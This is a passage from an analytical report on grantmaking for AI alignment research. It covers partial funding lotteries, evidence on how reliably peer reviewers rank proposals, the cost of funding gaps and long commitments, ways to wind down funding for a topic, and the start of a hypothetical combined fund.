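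Fang and Casadevall suggested a similar measure for people instead of topics, in which new investigators would enter a separate draw with better odds. They would also let programme officers step in if bad luck left an important field short of money. That would correct an unlucky draw but would not help a field with few proposals in the pool.

Dividing the awards in advance caps one topic and sets a floor for the others, so applicants can evade it as they would a cap, by relabelling their projects. With the 18–12 split, relabelling would raise a project's chance from 51% to 80%. The funder also needs broad categories, because spreading 50 proposals over the 21 areas of Coefficient's 2025 call would leave an average of two or three in each draw.

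### Whether applicants would take more risks

A lottery might still change the pool of proposals over time by reducing the advantage of writing what reviewers favour. For example, a researcher might be choosing between a familiar project and an unusual one. If the familiar project has a 50% chance in a ranked competition and the unusual one 10%, the researcher would have to value the unusual project five times as highly to propose it. If the familiar project instead has an 80% chance of qualifying for a lottery and the unusual one 60%, and 60% of qualified proposals win, their overall chances are 48% and 36%. The researcher would then have to value the unusual project only a third more highly.

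This depends on reviewers' willingness to call unusual work good enough. If they hold unfamiliar ideas to a stricter standard, they will reject unusual projects before the draw and the incentive won't change. For similar reasons, some critics doubt that partial lotteries go far enough. One prefers a pure lottery with much more block funding, money that institutions receive without competing for each project.

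The incentive to please reviewers also depends on the lottery's design. A two-step lottery weakens it most, because all qualifying proposals have equal odds and pleasing reviewers brings no benefit beyond qualifying. A three-tier lottery restores some of the incentive, since applicants can still aim for the top tier, where funding is certain. In the Clipped Linear Lottery, every extra point from a reviewer raises a proposal's chance of funding until it reaches 100%. A funder worried mainly about arbitrary decisions might choose the Clipped Linear Lottery, while one worried about conformity would do better with a two-step lottery and a low bar for entry.

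A lottery with equal odds gives applicants an incentive to submit many adequate proposals instead of one good one. Fang and Casadevall's limit of one application per draw would help prevent this.

### Why lotteries don't suit active grantmaking

Published accounts of how Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute choose their grants describe no lottery among proposals. Some donors in effective altruism, a movement that funds much alignment work, have used "donor lotteries," but these select a donor rather than a proposal. Donors pool their money, and the winner decides where it goes.

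A lottery would be easiest to try in a small call with a fixed budget and many similar proposals, such as the grantmaking.ai round. It would fit very little of Coefficient's active grantmaking, which usually starts with one suitable founder rather than a pool. To hold a draw, Coefficient would have to recruit several founders for the same gap, spend weeks on each, and then turn most of them away at random, and those founders might reasonably refuse the next invitation.

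A lottery also rations money, but Coefficient is short of grantmakers and of projects that meet its bar. If it finds three good founders for a neglected topic, it can probably fund all three. Gross and Bergstrom mention scouting by programme officers as another way to avoid wasted proposals, but warn that it may favour people who are already successful. Coefficient has chosen scouting, and each time it moves a grantmaker from open calls to recruitment, there are fewer grants that a lottery could cover.

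## What funders' lotteries have shown

The case for partial lotteries assumes that reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones but can't reliably rank the good ones. Research on peer review mostly supports this assumption, although scores carry some information. Funders that have tried lotteries have learned much more about who applies than about the resulting research.

### How well reviewers can rank proposals

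Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, imitated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or written comments. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

Discussion makes reviewers agree more with others on their panel, but not with other panels reviewing the same applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels.

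These results probably make reviewers look worse than they are, because the NIH had eventually funded every application in the sample. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, show that agreement can appear to vanish when all the applications are good. They analysed 72 biomedical applications, each with three reviews. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single reviewer, it was 0.37 across all 72 applications, but much lower among the best ones, and sometimes zero. Still, agreement was also low in another experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications, only half of which had won funding.

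*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and reports that a single reviewer's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviews raises reliability. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.25, the average of three reaches 0.5 and the average of nine reaches 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. The Norwegian funders used three to five reviewers per application on average and would have needed 8 to 14 to meet that standard. Choosing specialists would not have solved the problem, since they disagreed with each other slightly more than other reviewers did.

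Reviewers agree more easily on what to reject than on what to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Part of this gap arises because good applications score close to the cut-off, where a small difference changes the verdict. But funders also have to make most of their difficult choices near the cut-off. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found that agreement was generally very high among reviewers of one group of European Union grants.

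Review scores can be informative even when reviewers' agreement is low. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints Li and Agha's study of 137,215 NIH grants, which compared grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar records. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, received 15% fewer citations and produced 7% fewer publications. The relationship was especially steep among the best-scoring grants, where supporters of lotteries expect reviewers to be guessing.

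Fang, Bowen and Casadevall's *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalysed the same data and found that scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity among grants in the top 20%. Both findings can be true because results vary so much between grants. Each grant's papers received 291 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 574. Scores can therefore predict a modest difference between large groups of grants but almost nothing about a single grant.

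Li and Agha's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many citations a funder would lose by drawing lots. Suppose a funder can afford half of the applications between the 10th and 20th percentiles. The funded applications would have an average percentile of 12.5 if it picked the best half and 15 if it drew lots, so the grants chosen by lot would receive about 4% fewer citations. A funder might accept this loss if the draw saved time or attracted better applicants. The loss would be larger if the draw covered a wider range of scores, and citations may not capture what matters most.

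Coefficient Giving relies mainly on one investigator for each grant instead of averaging several scores. The investigator probably learns more than a panel member would, but the decision may depend heavily on who investigates. Coefficient could test this by giving the same few applications to two grantmakers who don't see each other's conclusions.

### Five lotteries and a university trial

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its Small Research Grants by lottery in 2022. Its fellows decide which applications meet a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners at random from all that do.

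The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which supports risky early-stage research, relies more on human judgement. Two members of the fund's board score each anonymous application, and an international jury discusses the most promising ones. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and judges others worthy of funding. The board then picks roughly the same number of winners from the second group by drawing sealed letters.

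| Lottery | What goes into the draw | Reported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| British Academy, Small Research Grants | Every proposal above the threshold | Over 1,100 applications in a recent round, around 60% above the threshold |
| Health Research Council of New Zealand, Explorer Grants | Shortlisted proposals | 88 researchers in a follow-up study |
| Austrian Science Fund, 1000 Ideas | Fundable proposals that the jury did not choose outright | 107 awards from 1,135 applications over five calls |
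| University of Leeds, internal fund | Proposals that failed one of six criteria | Six proposals in the draw, one funded |

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to settle close decisions around its funding line, so any effect on who applies or what they propose would be hard to detect. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation used a partial lottery in Experiment!, another programme for risky ideas.

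### More applicants and a different mix

The British Academy received about 600 applications a round before it introduced the lottery and over 1,100 in a recent one, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). About 660 proposals now pass the threshold, more than the total it used to receive. If the Academy still makes the same number of awards, the average applicant's chance of winning has fallen by about 45%.

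The lottery seems to have caused much of the increase. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes, before and after the change, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*. They found that about 500 more people a year applied for small grants. Emond works at the Academy, but the comparison is more informative than the raw totals because it allows for changes that affected all three schemes.

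The mix of applicants changed as well. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. For Black and Black British researchers, the share of applications rose from 3% to 4% and the share of awards from 2% to 3%. Both groups' share of awards stayed about one or two percentage points below their share of applications. The awards became more diverse mainly because the applicants did. A draw can't favour anyone by ethnicity, so the remaining gap must come from the threshold, chance or rounding.

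Lotteries don't always attract more applicants. 1000 Ideas had a lottery from the start, and its applications fell from 306 in 2020 to 158 in 2022 before recovering to 222 in 2025. Leeds received 35 applications under its old system and 32 with the lottery. Applicants may not know about the draw. Only 48% of unsuccessful Austrian applicants said they had known about it when they applied.

An alignment funder might welcome a surge of new applicants if it suspects that outsiders don't apply because they expect insiders to win. But a wider mix of applicants may still propose work on the same starred topics.

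### Research quality and range of topics

*Randomisation in funding allocation* (Stafford, 2025) lists outcomes that trials of research funding should measure, including the number of applications, diversity, attitudes, the time applicants and reviewers spend, and the quality and originality of projects. Funders have collected plenty of evidence on application numbers, diversity and attitudes, some on time, and very little on quality or originality. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because the first three years were too short to judge research funded by grants that can last two years.

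New Zealand's lottery has produced the only randomised comparison of research output among these programmes. The Health Research Council began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013, so winners and losers differed only by luck. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. The plausible range for papers was 0.67 to 1.39, so winning could have reduced output by a third or raised it by almost 40%.

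This study compared winning a grant with losing one, so it can't show whether a lottery picks better or worse projects than ordinary peer review. It does show that a funder can use a lottery to measure what its own grants achieve, but this requires many researchers. Halving the width of the plausible range would take about four times as many as this study had, or roughly 350. An alignment funder with 50 proposals in a draw each year would need seven years to reach that number. It could learn sooner from simpler outcomes, such as whether the losers were still working on alignment a year later.

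The Austrian evidence covers more outcomes but is harder to interpret. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared the programme's projects with FWF's ordinary ones. The 1000 Ideas projects combined disciplines in more unusual ways and their citation counts varied more, but their average citation impact was not clearly different. Besides using a lottery, the programme hides applicants' names, asks for risky ideas and gives smaller, shorter grants. Any of these features could explain the differences, so the comparison does not isolate the lottery's effect.

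The evaluators also conclude that the lottery favoured novelty. Among proposals in the draw, applicants were about 10 percentage points more likely to win if their past work was one standard deviation more interdisciplinary, and about 16 points less likely if it was one standard deviation more highly cited. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* presents this as a sign that the lottery changes what the fund supports. But a fair draw gives every proposal the same chance, so it can remove the advantage of a strong citation record but can't make that record a disadvantage. The pattern is probably luck in a small sample, or a result of how the analysis sorted the proposals. The evaluators warn that the pool was too small for precise estimates.

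Applicants' own descriptions don't suggest that the jury avoided risk. Of the applicants the jury chose outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those in the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the difference between them may mean little. Even so, a jury told to look for risky ideas may be able to find them without a lottery. An alignment funder could try such instructions first, since they cost almost nothing.

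None of these results shows whether lotteries reduce crowding. The closest evidence comes from the Austrian applications, where the ten most common disciplines accounted for 66% of applications in 2020 and 78% in 2025, so the pool became more concentrated while the lottery was running. This is weak evidence, because disciplines are much broader than alignment topics and other things may have changed. Even so, 70% of winners and 44% of unsuccessful applicants associated the lottery with more opportunities for thematic diversity.

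Better evidence would require controlled trials, preferably run by several funders at once, as Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues recommend in *Research funder's handbook*. To study crowding, a funder could randomly assign similar proposals to a ranked competition or a lottery and compare the topics that win. This would show how a lottery changes reviewers' choices. Finding out whether a lottery changes what people propose would take longer, because applicants would have to know which system they faced before writing their proposals.

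### What applicants object to

Most applicants to Austria's 1000 Ideas programme accepted its lottery, including 81% of winners and 57% of unsuccessful applicants. Anonymous review had more support, at 97% and 85% respectively. Many applicants were more doubtful about using lotteries for larger grants. This suggests that a lottery would be easier to introduce in a round of small grants like grantmaking.ai's than for grants on which a whole organisation depends.

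Davies and Ingram (2025), in *Sceptics and champions*, asked people at the University of Leeds about its lottery for projects to improve research culture. Of the 12 applicants who replied, four were not at all convinced by the reasons for it and only two were totally convinced. Reviewers and moderators were more positive, but the moderators belonged to the team that ran the scheme. Only one project won through the draw, so most respondents were reacting to the idea of a lottery rather than to its results.

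**Unfairness.** Several Leeds applicants disliked having careful work left to chance, and one argued that funders should be able to justify their decisions. Many Austrian interviewees, however, said that ordinary peer review already contains hidden randomness. The studies of reviewers support this, but even noisy review, unlike a draw with equal odds, gives better proposals a somewhat higher chance of funding.

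A draw can also remove help that some applicants need. One Leeds reviewer said that early-career researchers sometimes benefit because reviewers make allowances for their inexperience. Leeds planned to repeat the draw if the first result favoured a privileged group, but an organiser who can reject a result can keep drawing until they get one they like. An alignment funder that wants to protect neglected topics would do better to set up separate draws in advance than to discard a draw that gave too much to a crowded topic.

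**Loss of quality.** About half of the Austrian respondents linked the lottery to a greater risk of funding poor projects. A Leeds reviewer complained that the strongest proposals in the pool had lost to others that were merely good enough. Funding the best proposals outright prevents the worst cases, and Li and Agha's figures suggest the average loss is small if the draw covers a narrow range of scores. The British Academy's system carries more risk because it funds no proposal outright.

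Among Austrian respondents, 22% of winners and 30% of unsuccessful applicants thought a lottery reduced the reputation gained from an award. An evaluation of the Volkswagen Foundation's programme found similar concerns. The Austrian fund does not tell winners whether the jury or the draw selected them, so none of them has to disclose that they were chosen by lot. Davies and Ingram prefer openness and suggest a short note on a researcher's CV.

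If a funder discloses that an award came from a draw, other funders have less reason to treat it as a sign that the winner is better than the losers. This would weaken one cause of herding, which could benefit alignment. But a first grant would also help winners less than it usually does in finding a second.

If a lottery attracts more applicants, their extra proposals can cancel any saving in effort. At the British Academy's new application numbers, each applicant would have to spend about 45% less time on a proposal to keep the total time unchanged. Surveys give little reason to expect this. In New Zealand, 75% of respondents said the lottery had not changed the time they spent on their application, and most Austrian applicants gave similar answers.

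Reviewers may not save much time either. Four of the seven Leeds reviewers who responded said they had spent as long as usual, and the other three weren't sure. The university did need fewer reviewers, 14 instead of 20, and all of them finished their work, whereas the previous round had 15 missing reviews. But Leeds had also switched to reviewing in pairs, which may explain the improvement. The head of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the British Academy's grants, said the lottery had reduced the burden on reviewers but did not say by how much.

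Lotteries more plausibly save effort on resubmissions. Applicants who lose a draw learn nothing about how to improve their proposals, which is frustrating but gives them less reason to rewrite them. Among Austrian applicants who lost the draw and applied again, 41% submitted the same proposal with superficial changes or none.

### AI-written applications

Some of the British Academy's extra applications may be due to AI rather than the lottery, because tools that can draft a proposal became widely available during the trial. Thomas and colleagues' comparison with the Academy's fellowships partly allows for this, since the same tools should have made fellowships easier to apply for too. But the tools may help less with a fellowship application than with a small grant, because an applicant's career record probably matters more for a fellowship.

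The NIH has already limited applications because of AI tools, which make it much easier to flood a lottery with adequate proposals. Suppose 600 people each submit one acceptable proposal for 200 awards, so each has a one-in-three chance. Someone who uses AI to submit five acceptable proposals has about an 87% chance of winning at least one award. If everyone does this, reviewers have 3,000 proposals to read instead of 600, and each person's chance of winning anything falls to about 29%, slightly lower than if everyone had submitted one.

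Fang and Casadevall's limit of one application per researcher would prevent this. The Austrian fund also discourages careless applications by barring most rejected proposals from the next call, though proposals that lost in the draw may be resubmitted. That rule will be harder to enforce if AI can quickly make a rejected proposal look new.

Neither rule helps if applicants use AI to raise weak proposals above the threshold. The six yes-or-no questions at Leeds included whether a proposal had clear aims, suitable methods and well-defined roles for the team. A chatbot could improve the answers to several of these without improving the project. Anonymous review makes this worse because reviewers can't check the proposal against the applicant's past work and must rely more on the text.

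Polished writing can mislead reviewers in a ranked competition too, but they can still try to pick the best proposals from a larger pool. Under a fixed threshold, every proposal that looks acceptable enters the draw, which lowers the odds for the good ones. The funder could raise the threshold, but this would bring back the pressure to please reviewers and might exclude unusual ideas first. It could instead talk briefly with each applicant before the draw to check that they understand their own proposal. At 15 minutes each, 660 conversations would take 165 hours, or about a month of work for one person.

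## Continuity of funding and researchers' job security

All four rules can make it less certain that someone with a grant this year will have one next year. That uncertainty harms research as well as researchers. Staff who have spent two years learning a difficult codebase take other jobs, and they may not have written down everything they know, such as which experiments failed and why. Datasets and software decay when nobody maintains them. People who expect a gap in funding may also avoid any project that would run past it, which harms research even if the gap never comes.

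### When a renewal arrives late

The NIH's standard R01 grants usually last four or five years before they need renewal, and the renewal money sometimes comes late. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used payment records from 31 American universities to see what laboratories did in the meantime. It counted a grant as interrupted if the new money came more than 30 days after the old grant expired. This happened to a little over 20% of renewed grants, and the longest gaps exceeded 300 days.

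The typical laboratory with a single R01 had four employees and spent most of its money on pay. Over 16 months, starting three months before the old grant expired, laboratories of this kind whose funding was interrupted spent 52% less than those whose funding was not, and 96% less in the worst month. Just after expiry, the interrupted laboratories were paying 87% fewer people from their NIH grants, and their spending took about nine months to catch up. Part of the early difference probably arose because the uninterrupted laboratories could start spending their new money up to 90 days in advance if they knew it was coming.

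Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending steady, although they still paid 22% fewer people just after the expiry.

Most staff eventually returned to a grant payroll, but a year after expiry, postdoctoral researchers who had depended on one interrupted R01 were still 13 percentage points less likely than their uninterrupted peers to be on any grant's payroll. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff. Some of them may have been paid by the university, which the records don't cover. But a university administrator told Tham that university money was harder to get for staff than for essentials such as live animals. Graduate students could teach instead, while postdocs would have to find new jobs. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* concludes from research on funding gaps that they push some people out of biomedicine,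 or out of work altogether, because of timing rather than merit.

Tham found no measurable effect on publications, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Laboratories may have used the funding gap to write up old results, so a funder that looks only at papers could miss the damage until well after staff have left.

Every laboratory in the study eventually got its renewal, so these figures show only the harm from waiting. Losing the grant would presumably be worse. The NIH also didn't choose at random which grants to delay, and it may have first paid the projects it valued most. This is a bigger problem for the publication results than for the spending results, because spending depends directly on whether the money has arrived.

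Funders can partly control funding gaps even when their own money arrives late. After the US government shutdowns of fiscal year 1996, the National Cancer Institute interrupted funding for more than 40% of its renewed R01 grants, while the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases did so for just over 10%.

Even a grant that ends on time starts slowly and winds down gradually. In Tham's data, spending rose during the first year, stayed fairly level, and then fell steadily in the last year. A three-year grant may therefore give a group only about one year at full strength, compared with about three for a five-year grant.

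### Long terms at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research, offers scientists much more security than the NIH does. It appoints people instead of funding projects, so they can drop an idea that isn't working without asking permission. First appointments in the 1990s usually lasted five years. The first review was lenient: about 16% of scientists lost their appointment, compared with 28% at the second. Those who lost it received money during a two-year phase-down, which gave them time to find other support without closing their laboratories.

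*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists appointed as HHMI investigators between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who had to raise much of their money from the NIH. It estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. Appointees also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that ranked below their own least successful earlier paper. The keywords on their papers also changed more, which suggests that they moved further from their old topics.

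The HHMI scientists and the comparison group had similar output for three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder reviewing the programme after three years would have seen no benefit. The delayed gains fit Manso's theory that people explore more when a funder tolerates early failure.

Azoulay and colleagues had no list of scientists who narrowly missed an HHMI appointment, which would have been the best comparison group, so they used prize winners. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from factors including earlier high-impact papers, NIH funding, field and career age. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI appointees, and compared how each group's output changed over time. They dropped four appointees whose records were too strong to match and 45 prize winners who had little chance of appointment.

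This method can adjust only for what appears in a scientist's record. If HHMI's judges were good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new, those scientists might have done it without the award. HHMI also gave its scientists a lot of money, and they published no more papers per dollar than the NIH-funded group. Nintil, a blog that covers science funding, calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true." Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* adds that even if the award caused the success, nobody can tell whether the amount or the length of the support was responsible.

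The study is reasonable evidence that generous, flexible support helps outstanding scientists take risks. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of giving five years of funding to someone who entered alignment last year and has no comparable record for a funder to judge.

### What a longer grant is worth to a researcher

Most professors would give up only a little money to have a grant for longer. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed 4,175 professors at large American research universities. They showed each professor a hypothetical grant lasting two to five years and asked how large a grant lasting six to ten years would have to be to be equally attractive. On average, the professors would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the shorter grant's value, for each extra year. Leaving out the tenth of respondents most willing to trade money for time lowers the average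 to about $34,000.

In another part of the survey, professors described how a grant of a given size and length would change their work. Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but only those with tenure became more willing to take risks. All the effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% altered the chance that a professor would choose a particular strategy by one or two percentage points.

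The survey answers probably understate how much alignment researchers value longer grants. Myers and Tham expected researchers to care more about a grant's length if they had trouble raising money elsewhere, and the survey supported this. Many alignment researchers have few other funders to ask. The survey also left out postdocs, who suffered most from funding gaps in Tham's study.

The result for professors without tenure gives funders reason to doubt that longer grants alone will produce bolder research. A three-year grant may not lead researchers to take more risks if they need to impress an employer after two years.

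### What long commitments cost new applicants

A funder with a fixed yearly budget can't promise money for later years without leaving less for new applicants. The NIH traditionally handled this by awarding four-year grants but paying for them one year at a time. In 2025 it began paying for many more grants in full at the start. Berg, who directed one of the NIH's institutes until 2011, calculated how this would change the number of new grants in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*.

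Suppose a funder has $48 million a year and every grant costs $1 million a year for four years. If it pays yearly, it can support 48 projects at once and start 12 new ones each year, because $36 million is already promised to older projects. If it switches to paying in full at the start, each new grant uses $4 million of that year's budget, which would cover the first year of four grants paid yearly.

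| Year | Promised to older projects | New grants | Projects running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $36 million | 12 | 48 |
| 1 | $36 million | 3 | 39 |
| 2 | $24 million | 6 | 33 |
| 3 | $12 million | 9 | 30 |
| 4 | None | 12 | 30 |
| 5 | None | 12 | 39 |

The number of new grants recovers by the fourth year, but by then the funder has made 18 fewer grants than it would have under the old system. The change harms the people who would have received those grants.

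The NIH made a smaller switch. The share of its money for new and competing grants that went to awards paid several years in advance rose from 16% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Berg estimated that doing the same in 2026 would reduce the number of new awards by about 970, or roughly 10%. A 4% budget increase would offset the loss. Berg sees the policy as a pretext for cutting research, but the estimate doesn't depend on that view.

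Berg also sees little benefit to grantees from full upfront funding, because the NIH has historically approved 98–99% of the yearly payments on existing grants. That record is less reassuring now. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) notes that the NIH has no legal obligation to pay for later years. Upfront funding doesn't remove the risk either, because the money stays in the US Treasury until the grantee spends it. A private foundation can give stronger protection by transferring the full grant to the grantee at the start.

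A foundation with a large endowment also has more choice than the NIH. Good Ventures could promise four years of support from its existing assets without cutting this year's new grants. It would lose some freedom to move the money if a topic became less valuable, which matters in a field that changes quickly. Small funds that raise money each year are more like the NIH. In July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), which paid many individual alignment researchers, had $993,000 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. It could not have safely promised 20 people $100,000 a year for three years, a total of $6 million.

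### The NIH's recent disruption

American biomedical researchers have had two unusually insecure years, but most of the causes have little to do with planned rules. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that the NIH made about 64,000 awards in the 2024 fiscal year, just under 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. The NIH spent its full grants budget in both 2025 and 2026. Some of the decline is probably only a change in paperwork, because a grant paid in full at the start needs no new award the next year.

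Late funding decisions caused problems even where the money eventually came. NIH spending was about 20% behind the previous year's pace from May to July 2025, and the government shut down from 1 October to 11 November. By the end of November, the NIH had awarded only about 5% of what it had awarded by that point in each of the two previous years. Universities cut staff and admitted fewer graduate students, according to the AAMC, whose members depend on this money.

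The government also ended grants that were already running. By April 2026 it had terminated 1,392 NIH grants with $539 million unspent, although it later reinstated many others that it had terminated or paused. Before 2025, the NIH had ended fewer than six grants midway in 13 years, according to a Supreme Court justice's count cited by the Congressional Research Service.

A sunset clause that the funder followed would give researchers years of warning and let existing grants finish. The terminations and the shutdown are therefore poor evidence about sunset clauses, but they show how quickly an institution can lose staff when it can't predict its income.

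NIH deliberately chose to pay grants in full at the start, so the effects of this design are more relevant here. The success rate for research project grants fell from 19% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, while applications rose 13%. The extra applications alone would have lowered the rate to about 17%, so most of the fall came from NIH making fewer awards. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers winning R01s dropped from 7,720 to 5,885. The funding rate fell by seven percentage points for both early-career and established investigators. NIH leaders acknowledged that the new upfront-payment policy had probably contributed to the fall among early-career researchers.

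By AAMC's count, the number of new and competing awards recovered in 2026 to within 2% of the 2024 level, though this does little for anyone who left research in 2025. Berg's model predicted some recovery, because grants already paid for in 2025 took no money from the 2026 budget.

### Softening the end of a topic

The cheapest way to protect researchers is to give them notice. R01 holders typically apply for renewal one or two years before their money runs out, which leaves time to try again after a rejection. An alignment funder could promise a decision on each topic at least six months before the end date. A full year would be kinder, but in a three-year term reviewers would have to decide after two years, and groups may have spent one of those years hiring. Notice also prompts the people with the best alternatives to leave first. Guaranteeing everyone's salary until the end date would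 give them some reason to stay.

Tapering a topic's funding costs more than ending it at once. If a topic has been receiving $6 million a year, a one-year taper at half funding costs 0.5 × $6 million = $3 million. The table compares this with other ways to end the same topic.

| After the last full year | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | None |
| Half funding for one year | $3 million |
| 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of normal funding in successive quarters | $3 million |
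| Two-thirds funding for one year, then one-third for another | $6 million |
| One more year at full funding | $6 million |

Two of these have precedents. Engineering centres that failed their reviews got a two-year taper, and Coefficient Giving often gives its farm animal welfare grantees an extra year. Cutting funding in quarterly steps is probably the better use of $3 million, because it lets people leave as they find jobs. If funding is halved from the first day, a group must either lose half its staff at once or carry on as before and close after six months.

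The $3 million still buys some research. If a dollar spent on the old topic produces 60% as much value as a dollar spent elsewhere, the funder gives up the equivalent of $1.2 million. In return, it keeps some specialists available for another year in case the decision to close the topic was wrong. If a funder with 20 topics of this size closed two in the same year, it would spend $6 million on tapers, or 5% of its $120 million budget.

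Bridge grants support groups that have applied for renewal and are waiting for an answer. The Good Science Project suggests that the NIH could give researchers with a single R01 up to six months of funding after it expires and deduct the money from any renewal. This is cheap when most renewals succeed. If a group spends $400,000 a year and has an 80% chance of renewal, a six-month bridge costs $200,000, but the funder gets it back four times out of five, so the expected cost is $40,000. Tham's results support limiting bridges to groups with one main grant, since laboratories with several could mostly cover the gap themselves.

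A fellowship tied to a person gives more freedom than a taper because the researcher can take the money to another topic. Twenty fellowships of $150,000, each lasting one year, would cost the same $3 million as the taper, but some researchers need about a year just to learn a new topic. Longer fellowships could protect researchers before their topic's funding is at risk. The NIH began something similar in 2015 with its MIRA grants, which offer more time but less money. The survey by Myers and Tham suggests that a funder can't cut the money by much before professors lose interest in the extra years.

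Portable fellowships can also weaken a funder's control over crowding. HHMI's scientists changed their subjects more than the comparison group did, but they didn't necessarily move to neglected ones. Alignment fellows might all choose the most fashionable topic. The funder could track what they work on and adjust its other grants to compensate, which would leave the fellows free to choose their topics.

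Datasets and software need separate treatment because people working on other topics may rely on them. In Tham's study, when laboratories' funding was interrupted, their payments to suppliers recovered more slowly than their payments to staff, so equipment and services may suffer even after staff return. For the $6 million topic, reserving 5% of the old budget would provide $300,000 a year for maintenance. The funder should ask for evidence of regular users outside the topic, because otherwise many groups would start describing their research as infrastructure.

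### The rule that threatens security most

Of the three mechanisms, sunset clauses threaten job security most, because they can end support for every group working on a topic at once. The specialists would all look for work in the same few months, and other funders probably could not fund them all. Much of the topic's unwritten knowledge would be lost as they scattered.

Caps, rotating priority lists and lotteries usually leave more of a topic's work in place than sunset clauses do. A cap may block some renewals, but the topic keeps its funding up to the limit. A rotating list mainly affects new applicants, although it is much harsher if the funder also refuses renewals on topics that have left the list. A lottery for new projects disappoints some applicants without taking away money they already depend on, and the unsuccessful applicants work in many different places.

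A lottery that covered renewals could be worse for job security than a sunset clause. A group with a 60% chance in each draw would have a 36% chance of getting through two renewals. Sunset reviews in public programmes have seldom ended more than about a tenth of what they reviewed, and at that rate a group would have a 90% chance of passing each review and an 81% chance of passing two. Funders should therefore use lotteries only for new projects, preferably small ones that don't pay anybody's whole salary.

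### Short grants in alignment

Individual alignment researchers often already have little job security. There appears to be no published figure for the typical length of their grants in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund once published fictionalised examples of its borderline grants, including a six-month stipend for independent safety research, and stipends of six to twelve months seem to have been common. Organisations can get longer grants, such as Epoch AI's three-year grant from Coefficient Giving.

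If a decision takes ten weeks, a researcher on a six-month grant has to apply for the next grant after about 16 weeks to avoid a gap in funding. The researcher will have only those weeks of work to show, which is a strong reason to choose a project that will produce something quickly, even if the funder has no sunset clause.

Researchers also bear risks from the funder's finances. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because it had less money, and it estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of its earlier grants that year. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so researchers who appeared to have an independent funder still depended partly on Open Philanthropy, the largest funder.

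EA Funds, which runs that fund, is now closing it and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that has a full-time team. EA Funds promises that the new fund will make fast, early-stage grants and tolerate failure. This should help people enter the field, but researchers who have shown they can do useful work need longer commitments, especially if funders start putting end dates on whole topics.

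Short grants let a fund with small reserves support more people, and they limit the loss when a newcomer turns out to be unsuited to research. A funder could keep both advantages by starting with a six-month grant and then offering people who do well a rolling grant, which continues until the funder gives six months' notice. If a researcher receives $100,000 a year, the funder would pay $50,000 after deciding to end the grant. The researcher would always be sure of at least six months' income and wouldn't have to reapply every few months.

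## Several rules in one fund: a worked example

No alignment funder appears to have combined several of these rules in one fund, so this example of how they could work together is hypothetical and all of its numbers are assumptions.

Assume a fund spends $40 million a year on five topics. Evaluations get 60%, or $24 million, and the other four topics get $4 million each. The fund pays every grant in three equal yearly instalments, and a third of each topic's grants start each year. The fund therefore begins every year with two-thirds of its money, $26.7 million, already promised. The remaining $13.3 million pays for the first year of new awards, including renewals. Berg compares such commitments to a mortgage and estimates that about three-quarters of the NIH's grant money is already committed when a year begins.

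### One cap, applied in two ways

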